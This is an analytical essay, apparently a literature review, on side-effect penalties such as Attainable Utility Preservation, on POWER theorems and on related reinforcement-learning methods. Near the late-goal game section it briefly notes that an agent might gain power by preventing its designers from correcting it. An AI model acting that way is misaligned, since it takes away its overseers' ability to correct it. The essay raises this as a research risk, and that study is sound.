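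There is a similar dispute about why AUP's performance declined as the number of levels grew. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli attributed the decline to PPO, which generalises poorly when it has to learn many levels. Another reviewer was not convinced, since plain PPO showed no significant decline. The auxiliary network is another possible cause. It had a million steps to learn its values whether there were eight levels or a new one every episode. Episodes last at most about a thousand steps, so with a new level every episode, its training covered a thousand levels or more. Even so, the worst AUP configuration caused fewer side effects than PPO at every number of levels.

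Small differences within the sweep may be due to chance. In the version the reviewers read, each entry was an average over three trained agents, and the default AUP agent had a side effect score of almost exactly zero. A reviewer found this suspicious because the learning curve for the same agent stayed above zero. The researchers explained that the sweep had recorded only the last episode, while the curve was a rolling average. In the main comparison, AUP appeared to cause less than 5% of PPO's side effects on this task with three runs, but the published figure, from 18 runs, is 27.8%.

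### Eight rewards that may all be the same

The sweep over the number of auxiliary rewards may not have varied the goal at all. When the autoencoder's code is a single number, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* uses that number as the auxiliary reward. In the supplement, the reward is instead that number multiplied by a random weight between 0 and 1. In both descriptions, every auxiliary reward comes from the same autoencoder. If the sweep used the default one-number code throughout, all eight rewards were the same or differed only by a positive factor.

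A positive factor doesn't change which policy is best. It just multiplies every Q-value. If the factors are c₁, …, cₙ and ΔQ is the exact change in value for the encoder's output, the penalty before multiplying by λ is

(1/n) × Σᵢ |cᵢ × ΔQ| = (average of the cᵢ) × |ΔQ|.

With one reward, the average factor can be anywhere between 0 and 1. With eight, it is usually within about 0.1 of 1/2. Adding rewards would therefore have made the strength of the penalty more predictable, without telling the agent about any new goal. The only other change was the number of separately trained networks.

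This is an inference from the published description, and Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli do not discuss it. It would be wrong if they trained a new autoencoder for each reward, or if the runs with several rewards used a longer latent code. If it is right, the sweep gives no evidence about how many different goals a designer needs, and does not conflict with the gridworld result, where the random rewards were independent.

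It also makes the poor results with four and eight rewards harder to explain, since averaging several networks for one reward should make the penalty steadier. The poor results may be due to chance, or the networks may have used up the training time. If each took a million of the agent's five million steps, four networks would leave only 0.9 million steps for the task, and eight would need more steps than the agent had. The published description does not cover how the researchers handled this.

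Longer codes do allow different rewards, but the rewards still resemble one another because all the weights are positive. For two long lists of weights drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the average product of paired weights is 1/4 and the average square is 1/3. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists pointing in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, is therefore about

(1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75.

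If the numbers in the code vary independently and by equal amounts, two such rewards have a correlation of about 0.75 across screens. Drawing the weights from −1 to 1 would reduce the average correlation to zero and include pairs of goals where one gives high reward to screens that the other gives low reward. The same calculation applies to the weights in the projection reward.

Changing the size of the code also changes the penalty's strength, because this version of AUP doesn't divide by the value of doing nothing. If each number in the code has a standard deviation of 1, a weighted sum of Z of them has a standard deviation of about √(Z/3), which is 2.3 for 16 numbers and 4.6 for 64. At the same λ, the penalty from a long code may therefore be several times as large. A larger penalty would normally reduce side effects, at least until the agent stopped working, yet side effects increased.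 This somewhat supports the researchers' view that the values themselves were poor.

### Correlated values

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli offer two hypotheses for why a single reward succeeds. The first, which extends the idea behind the gridworld experiments, is that destroying patterns lowers optimal value for a wide range of goals, so it will usually lower that value for any one goal drawn at random.

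One reviewer found the argument unconvincing because it mixes variation in the reward with variation in the action. Suppose value falls for 80% of all pairs of a random reward and a destructive action. Every reward may detect 80% of destructive actions, in which case one reward gives decent protection. Or 80% of rewards may detect every destructive action and the others none, in which case one designer in five gets a useless penalty. Only experiments with several rewards can distinguish these cases, and the runs with a one-number code probably used just one.

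The theorems in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* do not settle the matter. The penalty is at least as large as the change in average optimal value, but a reviewer noted that nobody had shown this change to be large when a pattern breaks. The reviewers discussed dropping the theory section. When a reader of the accompanying post of the same name asked whether random goals approximate an agent's options in general, Turner said that intuitively they should, but that there was no theorem yet for learned values in deep reinforcement learning.

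Another reviewer prompted a more informative test by asking whether the task reward would work as the auxiliary reward. When the researchers tried it, the agent earned about as much reward and caused about as many side effects as plain PPO. They explained that changes in the agent's ability to do the task did not correlate with side effects.

This is a counterexample to any broad claim that optimal values rise and fall together. An agent can place cells on blue squares whether or not the green patterns elsewhere survive, so breaking them barely lowers the optimal value for this goal. The result also makes it less likely that any learned penalty would make an agent more careful just by reducing the reward for acting. This second conclusion is weaker, because the two auxiliary rewards may have produced penalties of different sizes.

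Unlike the task reward, the encoder and projection rewards depend on the whole screen, including the green cells. When the agent destroys a pattern, it changes the screen for the rest of the episode, which can change these rewards at every later step. Both penalties may therefore work by discouraging lasting visible changes, much as the gridworld penalty would have discouraged a permanent scratch on the crate. That is useful when the things worth protecting are visible, but an agent can lose important options without changing the screen much.

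### Reward shaping

The second hypothesis is that the penalty acts as reward shaping, which means giving an agent extra rewards or penalties during training to help it learn a task faster. For example, a trainer might reward a dog for approaching a hoop before it has jumped through. Shaping usually requires knowledge of the task, so *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* calls it intriguing that a randomly generated reward might have the same effect.

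As evidence, the researchers note that the AUP agent caught up with PPO on append-still-easy despite its late start, and earned more reward than PPO on append-spawn. A penalty cannot raise the maximum task reward an agent could earn, because an agent without the penalty could follow the same policy. The improvement must therefore come from training. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects would always reduce performance. The researchers reply that this may be true of optimal policies but not of learned ones.

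The penalty might help by discouraging movement. Nearly every action changes the auxiliary value slightly compared with doing nothing, so wandering around adds to the penalty. An agent that takes a shorter route incurs a smaller penalty and also walks past fewer green patterns. This explanation fits append-spawn, where the AUP agent finished sooner than PPO, but not append-still, where AUP had much longer episodes than PPO and still caused fewer side effects.

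Shaping and option value are compatible, since a penalty based on perfectly accurate values could still speed up learning. But shaping makes a reduction in side effects weaker evidence that the values are accurate, because an agent that learns its task sooner and wanders less will disturb less even if the penalty doesn't depend on green cells. Turner later added a note to the post, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, warning readers against thinking of reward functions as goals. He wrote that in deep learning, reward mainly determines how strongly each experience changes the network. On this view, the penalty's effect on the agent during training needs separate investigation, even if the penalty's formula has a clear interpretation.

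### How learned values can differ from optimal ones

Several features of the SafeLife training could have pulled the learned Q-values away from the optimal ones.

PPO's value estimates depend on the auxiliary agent's current policy. Suppose the agent usually collects its auxiliary reward by one route, and a change to the level closes that route. If another route takes ten steps longer, the optimal value falls by about 26% at γ = 0.97. If the agent has not learned the other route, the value of its policy may fall to zero. Opening a route that the policy never takes would change the optimal value but not the learned one. At best, then, the network estimated the value achievable by an agent with a million steps of practice.

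The frozen network was also applied to unfamiliar situations. It had been trained on the states that the auxiliary agent visited while maximising the encoder reward, whereas the final agent was building patterns on blue squares. The auxiliary agent may have encountered few half-finished patterns of this kind, and nothing corrected the network's errors on them.

The value of doing nothing is especially important because it appears in every penalty. PPO learns an action's value from the times the current policy takes it. If the auxiliary agent rarely stood still, its estimates of that value were based on little data. An estimate that is too high by 1 adds 1 to the penalty for every harmless action in that state. It also removes the penalty for an action that actually raises the auxiliary value by 1.

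Even a perfect network would give little weight to effects far in the future, because at γ = 0.97 the agent's effective horizon is only about 33 steps. That is probably long enough to capture the death of a block of green cells, which happens within a few steps, but it could miss a moving pattern that reaches another part of the level much later. Turner raised a related concern about robots in reply to a comment on *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, saying that a large effect a mile away might not show up in any auxiliary value.

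Random errors also add to the penalty, because AUP takes absolute values, and the size of this effect can be calculated. Suppose an action changes nothing, but the estimated difference between its value and the value of doing nothing has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average penalty for this harmless action, before multiplying by λ, is

σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ.

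Averaging over eight networks with independent errors makes the penalty less variable but leaves its mean at 0.8σ. To lower the mean, the designers would have to average the differences before taking the absolute value, which would bring it to about 0.28σ. That works when all the networks estimate the same reward. If they estimate different rewards, it would also cancel real gains on some goals against real losses on others, and AUP is supposed to penalise both.

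The floor makes small real changes hard to tell from no change:

| Real change in value | Average penalty before λ | Excess over a harmless action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80σ | 0 |
| 0.5σ | 0.90σ | 0.10σ |
| σ | 1.17σ | 0.37σ |
| 2σ | 2.02σ | 1.22σ |
| 3σ | 3.00σ | 2.20σ |

A change of half a standard deviation increases the average penalty by only 12%, but a change of three standard deviations almost quadruples it. The network therefore doesn't have to be very accurate to discourage an agent from destroying whole patterns, as long as those changes are large compared with its errors.

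Nobody has published σ for the SafeLife networks, but even a modest error would matter. If σ were 0.5 and λ were 0.1, an agent would lose an average of 0.04 points for each harmless action. Over 500 actions it would lose 20 points, as much as it earns for almost seven cells on blue squares. At λ = 5, the same errors would produce a penalty of 2 points per action, which alone could explain why the agents in the sweep stopped moving. But accurate values might produce the same behaviour, since ordinary movement also changes what an agent can achieve.

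### Random rewards as a training aid

Other researchers have had agents predict the values of random rewards for a different purpose, to help the agent's neural network learn useful features of the environment. They call the random rewards random cumulants and the extra predictions auxiliary tasks. The network has a shared part that processes the screen and several outputs, one for the main task and one for each extra prediction. Training the extra outputs also changes the shared part, which can improve performance on the main task.

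*The Value-Improvement Path* (Dabney, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) explains why an agent may need this help. As its policy improves, both the states it visits and their values change, so the network has to solve a series of different prediction problems. A deep network tends to overfit to the current one and may lose features it will need later. Dabney and colleagues had an agent make extra predictions based on its past policies, which roughly doubled its average performance on Atari games.

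The researchers froze AUP's network at one point in such a series, so its features may suit the auxiliary agent's last policy better than the states another agent reaches. This work also narrows down the shaping hypothesis. Auxiliary tasks usually help through shared features, but in SafeLife the researchers trained a new agent with its own network for the penalised task, so any speed-up must have come through the reward signal.

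*Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and similar work define the extra predictions as values under one common policy. Even if accurate, these values cannot measure POWER, because under a fixed policy the average value over independent uniform rewards is the same in every state. This doesn't matter when the predictions are only used to refine the network's features.

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, studied how learned values change during training. In their simplified model, temporal-difference learning removes some parts of the error much faster than others. A part of the error whose expected value at the next state is ρ times its value at the present state shrinks at a rate of 1 − γρ. At γ = 0.97, after ten units of training time, 74% remains of an error that is the same in every state (ρ = 1), but only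 0.6% of one with ρ = 0.5.

This helps AUP because the errors that remain after a short training run are mostly similar in neighbouring states, so they largely cancel when the agent compares an action with doing nothing. However, the model leaves out sampling noise and the network's architecture, and errors from those sources might not cancel.

The same mathematics gives a reason for caution about the correlation hypothesis. Under a fixed policy, a slowly varying part of a random reward (ρ = 0.99) contributes to the value with a weight of about 25, while a part with ρ = 0.5 has a weight of about 1.9. Learned values for unrelated rewards therefore tend to share the same broad patterns across an environment. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) shows a similar bias in the features that a network learns from random rewards. But AUP depends on differences between neighbouring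 states, where the broad patterns mostly cancel, so a correlation between values for different goals would not show that the changes AUP penalises are also correlated.

Lyle and Rowland also tested random cumulants on Atari games. Their agent generally did well when rewards were sparse, including in *Montezuma's Revenge*, although training was unstable in one other game. *Proto-Value Networks* (2023) increased the number of auxiliary tasks and the size of the network together, and learned features that let a simple linear method play Atari games about as well as established algorithms. More tasks can evidently help when they differ from one another and the network is large enough to learn them, but the SafeLife sweep may have met neither condition.

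Success of this kind is weak evidence that the predicted values are accurate. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an experiment in which agents navigated better when they had to predict a depth map than when they received the map as an input. According to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), predicting random features can improve a network's representation even when training on the main task does not update it. An agent can therefore benefit from predicting random features that nobody would use as measurements.

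### Which explanation fits better

The best argument for option value is that the quality of the auxiliary reward and its Q-function seems to have mattered. Side effects increased with longer codes, whose values were harder to learn, and using the task reward gave no protection. If the benefit came only from noise or a general penalty for acting, neither change should have made much difference. The protection also mostly lasted when training continued from 5 to 15 million steps in three runs per task. Side effects fell by a further 24% on append-still-easy, 53% on append-still and 12% on prune-still-easy, but rose by 17% on append-spawn.

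The case for a training artifact rests on the higher task reward, the shorter episodes on some tasks, and the lack of benefit from additional rewards. Only the first is strong. It shows that the penalty affected learning, but a penalty that really measured lost options could have had the same effect. The lack of benefit from additional rewards isn't evidence either way if the rewards were identical.

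The network's values therefore probably did respond to broken patterns, and noise alone is unlikely to explain the reduction in side effects. It is still unknown whether those values tracked what the agent could achieve. The researchers never compared the values with optimal values or measured the agent's performance on a second goal, and a network that only predicted lasting changes to the screen would explain the results about as well.

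### Experiments that would tell them apart

The easiest test needs only saved networks and recorded episodes. A researcher could group the agent's actions by effect, such as breaking a green pattern, pushing a crate or walking through empty space, and compare the changes in auxiliary value before taking absolute values. If breaking patterns usually lowers the value, that supports the option value explanation. If it raises the value as often as it lowers it, the penalty is responding to change whether or not the agent has lost anything. One reviewer suggested a related test of whether the penalty predicts the side effect score.

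Retraining the Q-network on the same encoder reward with new random seeds would give an estimate of σ. If two networks' differences for the same actions have a correlation r, and their errors are independent and equally large, then a share r of the variance is common to both and the rest is error. At a correlation of 0.5, the error variance would equal the shared variance. The runs with two, four and eight rewards may already have produced suitable networks, if those rewards were the same. Agreement would not prove the values right, because networks that explored the same eight levels in the same way could have the same errors.

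Small levels would allow a direct check against optimal values. A 3 × 4 board has 12 × 3¹¹ (about 2.1 million) arrangements if each cell apart from the agent's is empty, green or grey. Value iteration can handle that many, and about 230 sweeps at γ = 0.97 reduce the initial error by a factor of a thousand. The researcher could then compare the learned and exact penalties for every action, including in states that the auxiliary agent rarely visited. Repeating the calculation for many encoder and projection rewards would also test the correlation hypothesis without approximation error.

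Control agents could show which part of the penalty is responsible for its effect. Each would train on the same task with the same average penalty per action, so that differences in penalty strength could not explain the results.

| Source of the penalty | What it would mean if side effects fell as much as with AUP |
|---|---|
| A fixed cost for every action except doing nothing | Discouraging movement is enough |
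| An untrained Q-network | The learned values are unnecessary |
| A trained Q-network with its penalties shuffled among states | The penalty doesn't have to match the situation |
| The difference in encoder output one step later | Detecting immediate visible change is enough |

The last control adapts an idea from a reader of Turner's post. Setting the discount rate to zero would not achieve the same thing. As Turner replied, the auxiliary reward depends only on the present state, so both Q-values would be equal and the penalty would be zero.

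Replacing PPO with a method that estimates optimal values would test whether the auxiliary agent's policy matters. The researchers suggested off-policy learning, which can learn about one policy from the actions of another, as a way to train the auxiliary values and the final agent together. Q-learning is the obvious candidate, but it tends to overestimate values because it uses the highest of several estimates, which is often one that happens to be too high. With nine equally good actions and independent errors of standard deviation τ, the maximum is too high by about 1.5τ on average. AUP's subtraction removes this bias only where it is equally large after both actions.

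Testing on held-out goals would provide the most direct evidence about option value. After an AUP agent and a PPO agent finish the same level, a researcher could train new agents from each resulting state on goals that played no part in the penalty, then compare how much reward they collect. A third set of agents should start from the state the level would have reached if no agent had acted. Some goals should depend on the green patterns and others should not, because an agent that merely avoids visible change would keep the first kind achievable but might not help with the second.

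## Choosing the distribution: goals a designer might later reveal

Anyone who tests an agent on held-out goals has to choose those goals, and the choice can reverse the result. The station has more POWER than the jammed waiting room under uniform rewards, but less if the only goal in D is to be in the waiting room. Comparing the power of two states therefore requires some account of which goals count.

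### Reassigning rewards to states

Turner and colleagues compare a distribution with all its rearrangements, in which the same rewards go to different states. For example, rewards of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 can be assigned to a waiting room, a station and a museum in six ways. A visitor in the waiting room always gets that room's reward, while a visitor at the station gets the higher of the station's reward and the museum's.

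| Waiting room | Station | Museum | State with more POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Waiting room |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Waiting room |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Station |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Station |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Station |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Station |

The station has more POWER in four of the six cases, and the waiting room could not have more in a majority of cases even with other numbers. Whenever the waiting room has more POWER, swapping its reward with the station's gives the station more. Each arrangement that favours the waiting room therefore has its own counterpart that favours the station.

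Turner and colleagues compare any two states where, after some relabelling of states, everything worth doing from one is also possible from the other. They prove that, for every distribution of bounded rewards, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards among states give the state with more options higher POWER as give it lower POWER. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, rearranging them does not change the distribution, so the state with more options never has less POWER. Turner and Tadepalli later extended this kind of argument to agents that do not act optimally, including some that learn from experience.

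The theorem counts rearrangements but doesn't weight them by how likely each one is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that designers usually try to write a good reward function, so we have some information about which goals to expect. Suppose a tired traveller has a 0.6 probability of wanting only the waiting room, 0.2 of wanting only the station and 0.2 of wanting only the museum. The waiting room then has a POWER of 0.6 and the station 0.4. The theorem still holds, but this traveller's goals follow one of the minority arrangements.

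We can calculate what share of goals must be unusual to reverse a ranking. Turner proves that POWER under a mixture of two distributions is the weighted average of POWER under each. If a fraction ε of goals reward only the waiting room and the rest have uniform rewards, the waiting room has a POWER of (1 − ε)/2 + ε and the station has (1 − ε) × 2/3. The station has more POWER as long as ε is below 1/7.

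The difference in POWER is much smaller when both states have many options. A state with a thousand lasting options has only about 0.001 more POWER than a state with five hundred different ones. If about one goal in a thousand rewards only one particular option among the five hundred, the ranking reverses.

Turner also shows that, when rewards are between 0 and 1, changing the distribution cannot change POWER by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of reward functions. If a designer's distribution is within 0.05 of the right one, every POWER value is within 0.05 of its correct value. That is accurate enough to distinguish the station from the waiting room, but not a state with a thousand options from one with five hundred.

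*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* treats giving every rearrangement equal probability as part of being ignorant of an agent's final goals. This is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't settle which distribution to use, because both kinds of goal in the earlier decision tree example can satisfy the condition.

### When the average and the majority disagree

Even with uniform rewards, the state with more POWER can be worse for most goals, as the earlier comparison of two and three lasting options showed. The mismatch is larger in the detour example from Turner and colleagues, where one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of goals.

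The same numbers arise if a very patient visitor stands at a crossroads between a harbour and the station. From the harbour, the visitor can stay for good or walk on to the station. From the station, the visitor can stay or go to the museum, but cannot return to the harbour. The harbour therefore offers three lasting options and the station two, which gives POWER values of 3/4 and 2/3. The visitor should go to the harbour for the third of goals that give it the highest reward, but for the rest it is a detour, because the station or the museum has a higher reward.

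Going to the harbour is better on average because the detour takes only one step, which hardly matters to a patient visitor. A visitor who misses the harbour when it is the best place loses the gap between the highest and second-highest of three uniform rewards at every later step. That gap averages 1/4, and the harbour is the best place for a third of goals, so the average benefit of going there is 1/12, the difference between 3/4 and 2/3.

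We should count goals to predict what an agent with a randomly drawn goal will do at the crossroads. But if we have to choose where to wait before we know the goal, we should use the average, because the average accounts for the size of each loss.

Tiny changes in the rewards also affect the average less than they affect the share of goals for which an action is optimal. Suppose every goal gives the station 0.001 and the museum nothing. Staying at the station is then optimal for every goal, but if the two rewards are swapped, it is optimal for none. POWER at the station is 0.001 in both cases. Turner uses a similar example to show that a small change in rewards can completely change that share.

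### Goals about whole histories

All these goals assign a reward to each state and add these up over time. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* points out that most theorems about power-seeking rely on this fairly specific assumption about what an agent could want. A goal can also depend on everything that has happened, as does the goal of never having opened a private letter.

Suppose a visitor chooses ten times whether to push forward or stay put. At the station, pushing forward takes the visitor to the other place. In the jammed waiting room, it only rattles the door. The table shows the expected best reward in three cases, which differ in what we draw uniform random rewards for.

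| What receives a random reward | Available from the waiting room | Available from the station | Expected best, waiting room | Expected best, station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each place where the visitor could settle | 1 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Each sequence of places | 1 | 1,024 | 0.500 | 0.999 |
| Each sequence of places and actions | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The station's advantage is largest when goals depend on the sequence of places visited, and it disappears when they also depend on the visitor's actions. A goal might give a high reward for pushing forward on only the second, fifth and ninth turns, which a trapped visitor can do as well as a free one. If each action has only one possible outcome and every state offers the same number of actions, every action leaves the same number of complete histories possible. Random goals of this kind therefore don't systematically favor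 keeping options open.

Attaching random rewards to states rules these goals out, which makes sense for most purposes because hardly anyone wants a robot to rattle doors on a schedule. But even drawing those rewards independently from a uniform distribution therefore involves an assumption about what people might want.

### A game in which the goal arrives late

A designer who has some idea of what people might ask for could base the distribution on that. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) describe a game in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* between a human who knows the true reward function and an assistant who knows only the distribution D it came from. At a random time, the human reveals the whole reward function. The assistant learns nothing more about the function until then, and afterwards follows the best policy for it. D therefore represents the designer's uncertainty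 about the goal. They compare the assistant to a driver between fares, who waits where it will be easy to reach a range of likely customers.

The assistant has to decide how to behave until time t. Write R̄(s) for the average reward of state s under D. The normalised expected value of the assistant's behaviour is then

(1 − γ) × E[Σᵢ γⁱ × R̄(sᵢ), for i from 0 to t] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ × POWER(sₜ)].

The first term is the reward the assistant expects while it waits, including the moment it learns the goal. The second is its ability to pursue the goal from then on. POWER appears because the assistant will act optimally once it knows the goal, so its expected future reward is the average optimal value of the state it is in. If D gives every state the same average reward, as independent and identically distributed rewards do, the assistant only needs to maximise its expected discounted POWER at time t.

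For other distributions, the best place to wait can depend on the delay. Suppose the assistant can wait at the station or in a lounge it can never leave. The lounge has an average reward of 0.6, so its POWER is also 0.6. Each place outside averages 0.5, and the station's POWER is 2/3. At γ = 0.9, the lounge is worth 0.6 overall, while the station is worth

0.5 × (1 − γᵗ⁺¹) + (2/3) × γᵗ⁺¹.

The station is better if the human reveals the goal by the third step. If the human takes longer, the assistant does better to settle in the lounge.

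The problem becomes easier to solve if the human has the same probability p of revealing the goal at every step. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli prove that the assistant can then treat the waiting period as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with discount rate (1 − p)γ and reward

(1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × E[V(s, R)].

If designers expect to correct the agent after about 20 steps, they should set p to 1/20. Without this result, the assistant would have to solve a general planning problem with hidden information, which quickly becomes intractable.

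Another form of the same reward is much like AUP. The agent receives R̄(s) minus a penalty equal to p/(1 − p) times the average value lost compared with doing nothing since the start. The factor p/(1 − p) corresponds to λ in AUP. It is 1/19 if the designers expect to correct the agent after 20 steps, and 1 if they expect to correct it after two. An agent should therefore care more about keeping its options open when its designers will soon give it a new goal.

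Unlike AUP, this formula rewards gains in average value. It also compares the present with a world in which the assistant never acted, whereas AUP usually compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli acknowledge that they have not derived AUP from the game, and say that choosing what to compare against and whether to use absolute values "remains more of an art than a science".

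Rewarding gains in POWER is safe in the game because nothing the assistant does can stop the human from revealing the goal. In a factory, an agent might gain POWER by preventing its designers from correcting it, or it might wander too far away for them to reach. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn of both risks. The value formula gives the assistant no reason to remain correctable, so designers would have to ensure that some other way.

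### Testing AUP on goals it never saw

The game can also be used to test an agent. The agent acts for a while, then the tester reveals a new goal and calculates how much reward the agent could collect in total. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli did this in the crate and pacing-human gridworlds described earlier. They compared an AUP agent with an agent that followed the best policy for the task reward alone. Both acted for ten steps before the new goal was revealed, with γ = 0.996. The AUP agent had 20 uniform random auxiliary rewards and a penalty weight of 0.01. Its auxiliary Q-values were computed by solving each grid exactly, so the result doesn't depend on how well a network learned them.

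Neither agent saw the three sets of held-out goals. The first set contained 1,000 uniform random reward functions. The second contained only the designers' full goal, which gives 1 for being at the goal cell and −2 for having caused the side effect. The third contained that same goal with every reward multiplied by −1. The table shows the AUP agent's score minus the other agent's.

| Held-out goals | Crate | Pacing human |
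|---|---|---|
| Random: mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Random: median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Random: share on which AUP did better | 78% | 49% |
| Designers' goal | 472 | 495 |
| Opposite of the designers' goal | −2 | −20 |

The large numbers in the fourth row come mostly from the side effect penalty. At this discount rate, losing 2 points at every step forever adds up to a discounted loss of 500 points. The AUP agent avoids this loss. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli expected this because AUP's designers had these test cases in mind.

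The last row is more informative. The opposite goal rewards the side effect, yet the AUP agent loses very little by not having caused it already, because it can still push the crate into the corner or bump into the human once it learns the goal. The other agent cannot undo the side effect. A designer unsure which of the two goals was right would therefore do better with AUP even if the intended goal had a probability of only 4% in the human task, or 0.5% in the crate task.

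In the human task, AUP did worse on slightly more than half of the random goals but better on average. As at the crossroads, a few large gains outweighed many small losses. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli do not know why the two tasks differ. Perhaps the human's pacing keeps changing the layout, so the agent cannot stay in a single high-reward layout while the human is there. The agent would then do better on many random goals by removing the human, and the AUP agent would lose only a few steps by doing so later.

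These random goals come from the same distribution as AUP's auxiliary rewards, so the test shows that 20 goals can represent others from that distribution. It is weaker evidence about goals that people might have, because the only ones tested were the designers' own goal and its opposite.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli also removed the absolute value signs from the penalty, and the agent behaved the same in both tasks. This is surprising, because the formula as printed would reward an agent for lowering its average value, and pushing the crate into the corner should lower it. Either the formula contains a mistake or something else kept the agent away from the corner, so the result is weak evidence about whether the absolute value matters.

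### Possible future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues take the agent's goals from tasks it might receive next. In their future task method, every state is equally likely to be the target of the next task, which gives 1 for reaching that state and nothing for anything else. The agent receives an extra reward of

β × w × Σᵢ F(i) × Vᵢ(s),

where F(i) is the probability of task i and Vᵢ(s) is the discounted reachability of its target from s. The weight w is 1 when the present task is over and 1 − γ before then, as if each step had a probability of 1 − γ of being the last. The coefficient β sets how much future tasks matter. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli note that this is approximately a special case of their game.

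An older method rewards an agent for being able to return to its starting state, which amounts to putting all the probability on one future task. In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent using this method avoided breaking a vase it could walk around. The method failed when the agent had to push a box. Even the careful push is irreversible, as in the crate task, so the agent took the shortest route and pushed the box into a corner. An agent that sampled ten possible future tasks avoided the corner, since some of those tasks involved moving the box.

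Including more tasks created another problem. In a restaurant with a conveyor belt, the agent took sushi off the belt before a customer could eat it, because some future tasks needed the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues analyse a simpler world in which a state 0 turns into a state 1 by default and cannot be restored. The agent has a reason to interfere whenever

F(0) > (1 − γ) × F(1).

At γ = 0.99, a designer could remove this incentive only by assigning tasks that need state 1 at least a hundred times the probability of tasks that need state 0, which few designers would consider realistic for a plate of food.

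Krakovna and colleagues therefore keep F unchanged and change which tasks earn credit. They compare the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing since the start. In a deterministic environment, the agent's credit for each task is the smaller of the two agents' values for that task, so it gains nothing by preserving a task that would have become impossible anyway. With this change, the agent left the sushi alone and still avoided side effects in the other tasks.

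### What other agents want

A penalty based on goals sampled for the agent can fail to account for harm to other people. An agent that leaves with the only key to a workshop can still do everything it could before, so penalizing it for losing its own options would not make it return the key. *Be Considerate* instead uses a distribution over the value functions of others in the same environment. When the agent finishes, it receives their expected value, multiplied by a "caring coefficient" that sets how much it should weigh others against itself.

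In one experiment, two agents act at the same time and need the same key to make a box. The other agent follows fixed rules, so its value is what it would achieve in practice rather than an optimal value.

| Caring coefficient | Learning agent's reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

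The learning agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so even a small coefficient is enough to make it return the key. When the coefficient is above 1, the learning agent lets the other agent go first.

Designers also have to decide how to combine different people's interests. This choice can change what an agent does even when everyone's goals stay the same. In another example, an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it for others. If it maximises their average value, it puts the doll close to most of them. If it maximises the lowest value, it puts the doll where the longest walk any of them has to make is as short as possible. If it only has to avoid making anyone worse off, it leaves the doll where it was.

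*Be Considerate* does not explain how to obtain a realistic distribution over other people's values, although it suggests observation, simulation and crowdsourcing. It also notes that different agents' rewards may have very different scales, so an average could mostly reflect the agents with the largest-scale rewards.

### How much the goals should depend on the task

With goals sampled uniformly at random, nobody has to foresee the harm. This is an advantage because a designer who could list every goal that matters could probably also write the correct reward function, and would have less need for a penalty.

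The disadvantage is that such goals don't reflect what people care about. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* illustrates this with noughts and crosses, where every final board has an independent random reward. In one position, all moves but one end the game at once, while the remaining move leaves five final boards open. Prolonging the game is therefore optimal for half of all goals, and each of the other moves for a tenth, but a lost board is as likely to have the highest reward as a won one. The post acknowledges that rewards in realistic tasks would not be independent.

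Task-relevant goals can give more weight to the losses that matter, and they need fewer samples. Reliably detecting a machine that is relevant to one random goal in a hundred takes 299 draws, but five are enough if half the tasks on a factory's work list use it. This difference could determine whether the method is practical when each goal needs its own trained network. SafeLife's encoder and projection rewards use less knowledge than a work list, since they depend on how the screen looks and not on what anyone wants from the level.

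A work list protects only what its designers thought of. If no listed task needs a clean floor, the agent isn't penalized for spilling paint unless the spill interferes with another listed task, and sampling more tasks from the list doesn't change this. *Be Considerate* raises a similar concern, that designers who use the wrong distribution may wrongly believe their agent is protecting people.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli suggest that existing penalties may work reasonably well across many distributions, but they leave the question to future theory. Krakovna and colleagues propose learning the task distribution from human feedback. A simpler option would be to draw half the goals from a work list and half at random. About 11 draws would then give a 95% chance of including a goal that needs the machine, and the same chance of noticing a change that the list's authors had forgotten, provided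 the change harmed half of all random goals.

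## Many auxiliary values without a separate network for each

A designer can sample a thousand goals almost instantly, but must then estimate the value of each one. In SafeLife, every auxiliary reward needed its own network and a million training steps. At that rate, the 299 random goals needed to reliably detect a loss affecting one goal in a hundred would take 299 million steps, about 60 times as many as training an AUP agent. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* acknowledges that separate networks may require a lot of computation. It also mentions a type of network, developed by Tom Schaul and colleagues, that predicts values for many goals at once, but its experiments did not use one.

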